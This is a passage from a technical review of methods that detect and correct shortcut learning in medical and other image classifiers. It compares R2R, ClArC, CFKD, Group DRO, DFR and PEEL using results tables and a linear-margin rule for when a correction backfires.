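The TCAV distance was misleading for the ECG model. Before correction, the inserted noise caused many false alarms, yet the distance was only 0.06, close to the value for no dependence on the noise. RR-ClArC and p-ClArC prevented most of these false alarms, but the distance rose to 0.09 and 0.10. An auditor using only this measure would have concluded that the model hardly used the noise and that the corrections slightly increased its use.

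TCAV counts only the images with positive sensitivity. If a correction reduced the sensitivity to exactly zero for every image, the TCAV score would be 0 and its distance from 0.5 would be 0.5, the worst possible value. Auditors should therefore also look at the sensitivities themselves.

SpRAy needs neither masks nor a CAV, so errors in these can't directly affect the result of a repeated cluster search. In the 2023 experiments, VGG-16 had an isolated cluster of band-aid images, which dissolved after the correction. But this check only works for artifacts that formed a cluster before the correction. The "L" markers in the hand X-rays never formed one, so finding no cluster afterward wouldn't show that the correction had worked.

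### When the measures disagree

The measures led to opposite conclusions about a-ClArC when Pahde and colleagues used it to correct EfficientNet-B0 for the inserted "Clever Hans" text. The table also shows the results for the same network and text on hand X-rays.

| Images | Correction | Artifact relevance | Accuracy with text | Accuracy on untouched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | None (control) | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
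| Skin lesions | RRR | 24.6% | 65.9% | 89.8% |
| Skin lesions | a-ClArC | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Hand X-rays | None (control) | 69.1% | 60.3% | 81.4% |
| Hand X-rays | RRR | 51.7% | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| Hand X-rays | a-ClArC | 24.7% | 64.9% | 77.0% |

On skin images with the text, a-ClArC more than doubled accuracy and did better than RRR, but the text received slightly more relevance than before the correction. On the hand X-rays, a-ClArC reduced the text's relevance by almost two thirds, but accuracy on images with the text rose by less than five percentage points.

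Pahde and colleagues attribute the high relevance on the skin images to a-ClArC encouraging other strategies instead of penalising use of the artifact. A simplified example shows how a model could become less sensitive to the text while still giving it much of the relevance. Suppose a network gives an image of a mole a score of 3 for "mole" and 1 for "melanoma", and the text adds 4 to the melanoma score. The network wrongly predicts melanoma, by 5 to 3. If fine-tuning makes the text add 4 to both scores, the network correctly predicts a mole, by 7 to 5. But the text still contributes 4 of the 7 points for "mole", or 57% of the relevance.

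The classification loss depends only on the differences between class scores, so a-ClArC does not train the network to remove a contribution that is the same for every class. RRR can reduce such a contribution because it penalises the gradient of the predicted class's score. An auditor could test whether this explains the result by applying LRP to the difference between two class scores rather than to a single score.

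In the skin results, this text lowered accuracy by 60.6 percentage points in the control and by 7.9 after a-ClArC. An auditor may conclude that the text now changes far fewer diagnoses, but not that the network ignores it. Text with a different size or wording might still mislead the network.

On the hand X-rays, the drop in accuracy caused by the text shrank from 21.1 to 12.1 points. About half of this apparent improvement came from lower accuracy on untouched images, so auditors should report both accuracies and not just the difference.

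When the measures conflict, accuracy on poisoned images should usually get the most weight, because it reflects the model's decisions. If that accuracy is good but relevance on the artifact remains high, that is a reason to test more versions of the artifact.

### When the inserted artifact damages the image

Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that results on poisoned and original test images are not fully comparable, because a pasted band-aid can cover part of a lesion. Comparing a corrected model with the control is still fair if both classify the same altered images.

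Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) measured this kind of damage in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, using ResNet-18 models trained on images without inserted artifacts. Adding noise to the test images lowered the AUROC from 0.754 to 0.709 for collapsed lungs and from 0.811 to 0.749 for malignant skin lesions. The models could not have learned the noise as a shortcut, so the researchers suspect that it destroyed useful texture. Adding small squares instead had almost no effect.

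An artifact can hide part of the image, so even a fully corrected model may do worse on poisoned images than on clean ones. A better target is the score of a model trained without the artifact on the same poisoned images. In 2025, Pahde and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 on skin images without the microscope circle, but they didn't report its accuracy on images with the circle. That figure would have shown how much of the 10-point drop remaining after RR-ClArC was due to the circle hiding part of the image.

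Developers can avoid pasting if they have enough real images in which the artifact appears with a class it doesn't usually accompany. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained models to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the disease was correlated with patients' sex. They reversed the correlation in the test data, so a model that relied on sex would make more errors. They also examined the networks' internal features and found differences between correction methods that the classification scores didn't show. A reversed test set isn't possible for band-aids in ISIC 2019, though, because all the band-aid images show moles.

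### When correction and evaluation share masks or CAVs

A faulty mask can make a failed correction look successful if developers also use it to evaluate the correction. Suppose a band-aid receives 40% of the relevance, split evenly between its left and right halves, but the mask covers only the left half. RRR penalises the model for using the left half, so the model might rely more on the right. If the left half then receives 2% of the relevance and the right half 38%, the measured artifact relevance falls from 20% to 2%, while the true value is still 40%. The poisoned test set wouldn't reveal this either, because developers would cut out and paste only the left half.

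Reusing a CAV is just as risky. RR-ClArC penalises the same sensitivity that TCAV uses, so a low value along the same CAV mostly shows that the fine-tuning minimised its own penalty. This is what happened with the vision transformers in the 2025 experiments:

| Artifact | Sensitivity, control | Sensitivity, RR-ClArC | Accuracy with artifact, control | Accuracy with artifact, RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
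| Microscope circle | 1.47 | 0.00 | 27% | 31% |
| Timestamp | 0.45 | 0.00 | 42% | 42% |
| Extra brightness | 0.38 | 0.00 | 25% | 31% |

Independent masks would expose relevance that the automatic masks miss. Pahde and colleagues had true masks for the inserted microscope circle, so they could correct VGG-16 with automatic masks and evaluate it with the true ones. Artifact relevance measured with the true masks fell from 45% to 8%, close to the 5% they reached by correcting with true masks. For real band-aids or pacemakers, someone would have to outline the artifacts by hand in a sample of images, preferably without seeing the automatic masks. A CAV fitted to different images could also make the sensitivity test more independent.

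Held-out artifact images show whether the correction also works for examples the developers didn't use to make it. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 neurons in a late layer of a melanoma classifier because they responded to rulers, plasters or red skin. They then pasted rulers and plasters from real test images into clean ones and gave other images a reddish tint.

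The model was still highly sensitive to these changes. The red tint, for example, reduced its accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Checking only that the 40 neurons no longer contributed would have missed this.

### When the test images come from the same source

Poisoned test sets and artifact masks only help with artifacts that someone has already found. An undiscovered shortcut shared by the training and test images will still raise the test score. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gives the example of a pneumonia model that relied on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Images from a new hospital can reveal this problem because the markers may be missing or no longer match the diagnosis.

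Both R2R papers tested corrected models on held-out parts of the same datasets used for training. Boland and colleagues tested on data from another institution, but their method prevents shortcuts during training instead of correcting a finished model. They trained a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the artifact. They then trained a "student" network on a larger set in which the artifact always appeared with one class, with a penalty for intermediate predictions that differed from the teacher's.

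The table shows AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs after the researchers inserted a small square at random positions in the CheXpert training images. The external images came from MIMIC, a collection from a different institution. CutOut, one of the methods they compared, hides random parts of the training images.

| Training | CheXpert, square equally common in both classes | CheXpert, no squares | MIMIC, no squares |
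|---|---|---|---|
| Images without squares | 0.752 | 0.754 | 0.737 |
| Images with squares, no countermeasure | 0.554 | 0.704 | 0.688 |
| Images with squares, CutOut | 0.584 | 0.741 | 0.730 |
| Images with squares, teacher and student | 0.761 | 0.763 | 0.763 |

The student did well on all three test sets. The model trained with CutOut was almost as good on MIMIC as the one trained without squares, but it performed poorly when squares were present. Good results on data from another hospital can therefore show that a model has learned valid signs of disease, but not that it would ignore an artifact those data don't contain. Developers still need a poisoned test set for the artifacts they know about.

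Performance can also change at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their convolutional network at the second US hospital, the share of fluid-filled lungs it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The network still separated X-rays with and without this finding fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, so the main problem was the threshold for reporting it. In Vietnam, the network's average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, which the researchers attribute partly to more accurate labels.

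A corrected model's score at a new hospital is most informative when compared with the control's score on the same images. AUROC is a better basis for this comparison than accuracy at a fixed threshold. If the correction removed a shortcut specific to the original hospital, the corrected model should score higher than the control. This comparison may show little for pacemakers, because they are likely to be more common among patients with enlarged hearts at the new hospital too.

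## How well does the cycle work with few images and imperfect labels?

Pahde and colleagues worked mostly with large datasets, and they knew which images contained the artifacts they had inserted. Developers often have far fewer images and have to find the affected ones themselves. Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender of the Technical University of Berlin tested correction methods under these harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They corrected the same models once with true labels for the shortcut and once with labels from SpRAy, which shows how errors in SpRAy's labels affect the correction.

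### Datasets with eight counterexamples

All five datasets have two classes and one known shortcut:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | dark or bright square | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | smiling or not | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | blond or not | gender |
| Camelyon17 | tumour or healthy tissue | colour cast of the hospital's images |
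| Follicles | primordial or growing follicle in a rat ovary | size of the follicle |

For each of the first four datasets, Delzer and Bender drew two samples of 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric sample, 98% of one class had one form of the shortcut and 98% of the other class had the opposite form. In the asymmetric sample, only one class was skewed, and the other was split evenly. Every rare combination of class and shortcut therefore had eight training images and two validation images. Follicles was less skewed. Of its 1,507 images, 155 showed large primordial follicles and 117 showed small growing ones.

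Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each sample. Their main measure was average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups formed by combining class and shortcut. They also reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network reached 99.0% accuracy on the validation images but 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each group.

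One study compared p-ClArC and RR-ClArC with three other methods. Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where its loss is highest. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with the same number of images from every group. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) works without group labels.

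### How CFKD works

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, developed CFKD after examining a follicle detector. LRP heatmaps suggested that the detector was not using the layers of cells that distinguish growing follicles, but they didn't show what it was using instead. Counterfactual images showed that it was using size, because the follicles in them grew or shrank.

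CFKD begins by using an image generator to alter an image until the model's prediction flips. For example, the generator might alter a photograph of an unsmiling person with a faint watermark until the model predicts "smiling". A teacher, either a person or another model, then compares the two pictures and decides whether the person is now smiling. The flip is true if the generator changed the mouth and false if it only made the watermark bolder.

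The algorithm adds each false flip to the training data with its original label, "not smiling". This supplies the previously rare combination of an unsmiling face and a bold watermark. Developers then retrain the model and can repeat the process. The 2023 version also added true flips, with their new label. Delzer and Bender discarded these because they usually belong to groups that are already large.

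The teacher only has to recognise the class, so nobody needs to name the shortcut or label the images that contain it. CFKD can create examples for a group that has no images, while Group DRO and DFR need some images from every group, and the ClArC methods need at least one class with both forms of the shortcut.

CFKD needs many more flips when there are several classes, because each flip covers only one change of class. Delzer and Bender generated four flips per image, or about 4,000 for a sample of 1,000. With ten classes, four flips toward every wrong class would require 36,000 flips, and the teacher would have to judge them all.

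CFKD measures progress by feedback accuracy, the share of flips on validation images that the teacher accepts as true:

$$\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{feedback}} = \frac{N_{\text{true}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

If the teacher accepts 600 of 800 flips, feedback accuracy is 75%. It should rise as the model stops relying on the watermark, because the generator then has to change the mouth to flip the prediction. In a 2023 experiment with a shift in brightness, Bender and colleagues found that feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on unskewed test images, while ordinary validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction.

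Feedback accuracy measures agreement with the teacher, so it can't reveal a mistake that the teacher and the model share. It also depends on the generator, which may fail to produce the change that would expose a shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tried four generators on Camelyon17 in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Average group accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with their own generator, SCE, but did not improve with any of the other three. Accuracy fell to 50.8% with FastDiME, which Weng and colleagues used to remove pacemakers from images.

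### Accuracy with true group labels

The table shows average group accuracy as a percentage. DFR, Group DRO and the ClArC methods used true group labels. CFKD used none.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO | p-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 |
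| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 |

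CFKD had the highest accuracy in six of the nine cases, and RR-ClArC was usually the best of the methods that need labels. But a method with good average accuracy can still perform poorly on one group. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD's worst-group accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC and 62.6% for p-ClArC.

On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The generated tissue looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise in pathology to judge whether a flip had changed the diagnosis.

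The conditions were unfavourable to DFR. Its developers recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. For most datasets, DFR had 32 images, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so there was little left to learn. On Follicles, DFR had 93 images per group and came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained.

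### Where SpRAy failed to recover the groups

SpRAy produced no usable labels for four of the nine samples: both versions of Blond, asymmetric Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17. In Blond, the clusters often reflected the colour of the background instead of gender. In symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out a black bar that covered part of some images, instead of the colour cast that Delzer and Bender were looking for. The bar may have been a second shortcut, because all the images with it showed healthy tissue.

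SpRAy's labels varied in quality. On symmetric Squares, only about three of the 1,000 were wrong. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six belonged. Every picture had the watermark and only its opacity varied, which probably made it harder to detect than a source tag that is either present or absent.

Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on maps of the explanations. They also tried many layers and settings, and they knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have produced the same labels.

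The next table shows how average group accuracy changed when SpRAy labels replaced the true ones.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | p-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
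| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons. RR-ClArC lost 11 points or more on Smiling and Follicles, and on Follicles it ended up below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Yet it gained 7.2 points on symmetric Squares, where the two sets of labels were almost identical. Better labels can't explain a gain that large, so chance must have played a considerable part. SpRAy also worked best on these five samples. On the other four, a developer who relied on SpRAy could not have used these methods.

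Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy except labelling by hand. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes two methods that infer group labels, but SSA needs a limited number of known group labels to start from, and GIC needs a comparison dataset with a different mix of groups. The choice of groups also matters. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), correcting with some groupings made models fairer, while correcting with others reduced worst-group accuracy.

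### Choosing settings with two validation images

Some of the variation came from how Delzer and Bender chose each method's settings. For the four methods that use group labels, they kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a group has two of these images, one changed prediction moves that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average by 12.5.

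The symmetric samples have four such images in total. A model that guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four correctly, so a search through 160 settings could produce about ten models that do so by luck. The ClArC methods were especially vulnerable to this because they have many settings, including the layer, the type of CAV and, for RR-ClArC, the strength of the penalty.

On asymmetric Blond, p-ClArC worked best on the validation images when it edited the first layer, but on the test images it worked best when it edited the sixth. On Follicles, the researchers' validation results led to the choice of an SVM-CAV, which gave 76.6% on the test images. A Pattern-CAV with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%, but the researchers could only know this from the test results.

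Wrong labels in the validation set made the choice of model even less reliable. On symmetric Smiling, Delzer and Bender examined the 20 RR-ClArC models with the best validation scores under SpRAy labels. One of them did almost as well on the test images as the best model from the search with true labels. The CAV from the noisy labels was therefore good enough for a successful correction, but the model with the best validation score was much worse.

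### How far the comparison favours CFKD

Bender helped develop CFKD, and both researchers co-authored the 2025 paper on it. That paper already contains the same CFKD results for the four symmetric samples and Follicles, and the same Group DRO and p-ClArC results. The 2026 study therefore does not independently confirm CFKD's advantage. It is more useful as an outside test of the ClArC methods, although its authors had a competing method.

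The teacher was also a model, which Delzer and Bender had trained on data without the skew. In 2023, Bender and colleagues called such a teacher unsuitable for real applications, because anyone who had the balanced data should train the classifier on it directly. CFKD needed no group labels, but it benefited indirectly from its teacher's training data, which the other methods did not have.

A human expert could take the teacher's place. In the 2025 paper, a person's feedback improved a model on Squares, though less than the model teacher's feedback did, and random feedback reduced accuracy to chance. However, judging the brightness of a square is much easier than judging tissue. To save work, the 2023 paper let the expert reject whole clusters of similar flips, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a teacher based on clusters prepared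 in advance.

Alavi analysed a related kind of error in a simplified linear model. A checker reviews edited images and sometimes accepts one whose true class has changed, so that it keeps the wrong label. A CFKD teacher would do the same by judging a true flip to be false. Suppose the valid feature agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the training images, and a shortcut that the edits don't address agrees with it in a share $\rho$. The model can still classify all groups correctly if the checker's error rate stays below

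$$\delta^* = \frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.90$, the limit is about 5.6%, but it rises to 50% if the edits address every shortcut. These figures don't apply directly to CFKD with a deep network, but they suggest that a teacher's mistakes do more harm when another shortcut remains.

### What this means for R2R

R2R's correction step depends on labels that start from a SpRAy or CRP search, so a poor search can lead to a poor CAV and a poor choice of settings. But Delzer and Bender did not test the complete cycle. They used the SpRAy labels directly, without the loop in which a person reviews the images that score highest along the CAV. They also fine-tuned the network after applying p-ClArC, which Pahde and colleagues did not do.

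The review loop could recover affected images that SpRAy missed. But the 24 faces that SpRAy wrongly put in the bold-watermark group on Smiling would stay there unless someone also checked the initial artifact set, which takes little time when it contains 30 images.

R2R also lets developers make up for a shortage of validation images if the artifact can be pasted. They can insert a band-aid or a ruler into many validation images of every class and choose the settings that work best on those, instead of relying on two natural examples. Shortcuts such as gender or follicle size are much harder to insert, so developers would need to collect more images of the rare combinations or generate them, as CFKD does.

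## How many rounds are needed?

Pahde and colleagues demonstrated consecutive rounds only once in their 2023 paper. They used RRR to correct a VGG-16 trained on skin lesions, first for skin markers, then for band-aids and finally for rulers. To keep the network from relearning an artifact, they left the earlier penalties in place, so the third round penalised all three.

### Three rounds on skin lesions

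The table shows artifact relevance and accuracy as percentages. Round 0 is the network before any correction.

| Round | Newly penalised | Relevance: skin marker | Relevance: band-aid | Relevance: ruler | Accuracy with skin marker | Accuracy with band-aid | Accuracy with ruler | Accuracy on untouched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18.4 | 45.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 80.1 |
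| 1 | skin marker | 13.1 | 35.0 | 21.3 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 68.4 | 80.0 |
| 2 | band-aid | 12.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 79.7 |
| 3 | ruler | 14.6 | 15.7 | 8.5 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 79.9 |

The relevance of each artifact fell most in the round that targeted it, and later rounds didn't undo the earlier gains. Skin markers regained a little relevance in round 3, but accuracy on images with markers stayed the same. Accuracy on untouched images never changed by more than half a percentage point.

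The diagnoses improved much less than the relevance figures suggest. Accuracy rose by about three points on images with band-aids or rulers and by only 0.6 points on images with skin markers. After round 3, inserting an artifact still lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 8.1 points. Some of this loss may come from artifacts covering the lesion. The experiment had no fourth round to test whether correcting for the same artifact a second time helps.

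Penalising skin markers also reduced the relevance of band-aids by 10.5 points, before the network was penalised for using band-aids. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the network's internal features for these artifacts overlap. If so, one round can partly correct several artifacts. Lower relevance didn't always bring higher accuracy, though. In the first two rounds, the relevance of rulers fell from 24.2% to 16.8%, but accuracy on images with rulers didn't improve until the network was penalised for using rulers.

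The researchers had found all three artifacts before round 1 and chose to correct one per round, which is why they needed three rounds. They could have added all three penalties at once, so the number of rounds does not indicate how long the cycle takes to converge.

Reveal to Revise reports finding no new shortcuts during these rounds, but warns that some might appear if developers retrain larger parts of a network to correct a strong shortcut. The paper has no comparison run that drops the earlier penalties, so it is unclear whether the network would have relearned the artifacts without them.

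### How correcting one shortcut can strengthen another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. The title refers to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto city or country backgrounds and adding a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck.

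The background and the added object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. Both match in about 90%, and neither matches in only 0.25%. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks and measured how far accuracy dropped when one or both shortcuts pointed to the wrong class. The table includes two correction methods from the previous section, Group DRO and DFR, which need labels for the shortcuts. The first column of figures shows accuracy on images with the same mix of groups as the training data, and the others show drops from that accuracy in percentage points.

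| Method | Shortcuts labelled | Accuracy, training mix | Drop, background misleads | Drop, object misleads | Drop, both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR | background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
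| DFR | object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| DFR | both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When Group DRO corrected only the background, the drop from a misleading object more than doubled. Correcting only the object doubled the drop from a misleading background. With labels for both shortcuts, the methods reduced both drops. The last column, which covers the images that the network handled worst, improved even when a method corrected only one shortcut.

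DFR had milder side effects than Group DRO. This fits the warning about retraining larger parts of the network, since DFR retrains only the last layer and Group DRO retrained the whole network here. But DFR also corrected the labelled shortcut less thoroughly, so there was less of an effect to shift elsewhere.

The effect can also appear when only the last layer changes. Li and colleagues discovered that networks trained on ImageNet use a watermark to recognise cartons. Adding a watermark to test images raised an uncorrected ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. After training the last layer to rely less on texture or on backgrounds, the increase was 36 points. This is weak evidence because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three images.

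Methods that infer the shortcut labels had the same problem, and the outcome depended on when in training they inferred them. After one epoch of training on UrbanCars, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the added object in 60.6%. After the second epoch, the two rates were almost equal. EIIL infers its labels from such a partly trained network. With the network from the first epoch, it reduced the background drop to 4.2 points but increased the object drop to 24.7. With the network from the second, the background drop was 21.5 points and the object drop was 6.8. An automatic search may therefore find only the shortcut that dominates when it runs.

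Li and colleagues avoided the trade-off by training a separate last layer for each type of altered image and combining the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, this limited the drops to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. Developers must know every type of shortcut in advance, so they could use the method after an R2R search but not in place of one.

### A rule for when a correction backfires

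Li and colleagues called for a theory of the effect. Alavi offers one in the preprint on PEEL, the loop that proposes, tests and trains on image edits. It assumes a linear classifier, one valid feature and several shortcuts that are independent of one another within each class. Each feature has a strength $s$. In one version of the theory, this depends on the share $p$ of training images in which the feature points to the correct class:

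$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For images in which the valid feature points to the correct class, the classifier's margin is

$$M = s_{\text{valid}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j .$$

The sums include only shortcuts that developers haven't removed. The classifier is right if $M$ is positive and wrong otherwise.

Suppose the valid signs of a disease have strength 1, a ruler strength 4 and a band-aid strength 2. The table shows the margin for every combination of helpful and misleading shortcuts.

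| Images | No correction | Ruler removed | Ruler and band-aid removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts help | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Only the band-aid misleads | 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |
| Only the ruler misleads | 1 − 4 + 2 = −1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Both shortcuts mislead | 1 − 4 − 2 = −5 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |

Before the correction, the classifier was right about images with a misleading band-aid only because the ruler outweighed the band-aid. Removing the ruler therefore makes it misclassify these images. The lowest margin still improves from −5 to −1, and removing the band-aid as well makes the classifier correct on every group.

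Judged by accuracy alone, the first correction would look like a failure. The classifier still gets every image with two misleading shortcuts wrong, because −1 is also negative, and it now makes errors in a group that it used to classify correctly. Ordinary accuracy also falls. The uncorrected classifier always follows the ruler, which by the formula for $s$ points to the correct class in 98.2% of training images. After the ruler is removed, accuracy drops to 88.1%, the share of images in which the band-aid points to the correct class. After the band-aid is removed too, accuracy drops to 73.1%, the share in which the valid signs do. A developer who judged each round separately might undo a necessary correction.

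The rule also implies that developers don't always have to remove every shortcut. The model classifies every group in the table correctly once the valid feature is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined. If the valid signs had strength 3, removing the ruler would be enough, because the remaining shortcut strength would total only 2. Removing the strongest shortcuts first minimizes the number of corrections.

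### How well the rule holds up

Alavi tested the rule on a ResNet-18 that classified images of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, including a coloured patch and a border. Removing one shortcut changed accuracy significantly in 72.5% of the 512 cases, and 97.6% of these changes were in the predicted direction. However, accuracy also fell by 8.5 percentage points on average in groups that the theory predicted would be unaffected.

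The evidence is limited, since the preprint has a single author and its theory of margins applies to linear classifiers, not to deep networks. Alavi discloses that generative AI helped develop the theory and draft the proofs, and that a model-based review then checked them. The results of Li and colleagues do fit the rule, since correcting one shortcut hurt some groups but helped the group in which both shortcuts misled the model.

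The theory also assumes that a correction removes a shortcut completely. When Alavi edited only half of the training images in a simulation, the classifier still partly relied on the shortcut, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. This may partly explain why the three rounds on skin lesions caused no visible harm, since RRR reduced but did not eliminate the network's reliance on the artifacts.

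The design of that experiment could also have hidden such harm, because Pahde and colleagues inserted one artifact at a time and reported accuracy over all test images. The rule predicts losses mainly in images where one artifact misleads the model and another helps it. Developers could check for these losses by pasting a ruler and a band-aid into the same image and reporting the results for each class separately.

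### PEEL's round counts

PEEL starts with a list of possible edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark. In each round, it applies the edits it hasn't yet adopted to held-out images and measures how much each one changes the difference between the class scores. An edit passes if this change is significantly larger than the change from harmless edits, such as mirroring the image. An audit then discards edits that alter the true class too often. PEEL retrains the network on images altered with all the edits adopted so far. Including the earlier edits serves the same purpose as keeping the earlier RRR penalties. PEEL repeats these rounds until no new edit passes.

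Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird's class in 95% of training images and a watermark matches it in 90%. The uncorrected ResNet-50 was 98.9% accurate on ordinary test images, but its worst-group accuracy was 66.5%.

Correcting only the background raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8% but lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. PEEL found both shortcuts in round 1 and nothing new in round 2. Its worst-group accuracy was 98.2%.

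The version of PEEL that proposes edits from the model's own mistakes needed a similar number of rounds. Alavi ran it a total of 11 times across this dataset, the original Waterbirds, and UrbanCars. In ten runs, it found every known shortcut in round 1 and used round 2 only to check for more. In the remaining run, it found the background shortcut in round 1 and the watermark in round 2, then stopped after round 3. Worst-group accuracy in that run was 93.5% after the first correction and 98.1% after the second.

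These counts come from favourable conditions, since the datasets have one or two known shortcuts and software could swap the backgrounds and objects exactly. When an image generator made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy on the two-shortcut dataset averaged only 78.9%. Alavi didn't complete a second round for this version, but did run a new search on one of the partly corrected networks. That search produced 16 suggestions about backgrounds and none about watermarks.

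R2R could have the same difficulty because its corrections are often incomplete. If a network still relies heavily on band-aids after round 1, the next search may find band-aids again, and a weaker shortcut may remain hidden until a later round. The number of rounds would then depend on both the number of shortcuts and how well each correction works.

### When many shortcuts support each other

Alavi planted eight shortcuts together in images of cats and dogs, each matching the label in 95% of the training images. Correcting four of them reduced average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on images where only the other four shortcuts were misleading. Ordinary test accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.2%, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the much larger drop on those images.

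A loop that evaluated edits by how many predictions they changed ended in three of five runs without correcting the network, because altering a single shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the predictions in the first round. It found one shortcut in another run and all eight in the remaining run. With its score-based rule, PEEL found all eight within two or three rounds in every run, because it could correct several at once. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 71.2%.

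Ordinary accuracy fell to 74.7% after these corrections. The network had used the shortcuts to classify images that it couldn't recognise from the animal alone. Requiring that no correction lower ordinary accuracy would have stopped the process far too early.

### Comparing stopping rules

The rules differ in what developers measure before they decide to stop:

| Rule | The loop ends when | How it can go wrong |
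|---|---|---|
| R2R (2023) | the search finds no more weaknesses | SpRAy and CRP may miss a shortcut |
| PEEL | no new edit changes the scores more than harmless edits do | the list of edits may not include a shortcut |
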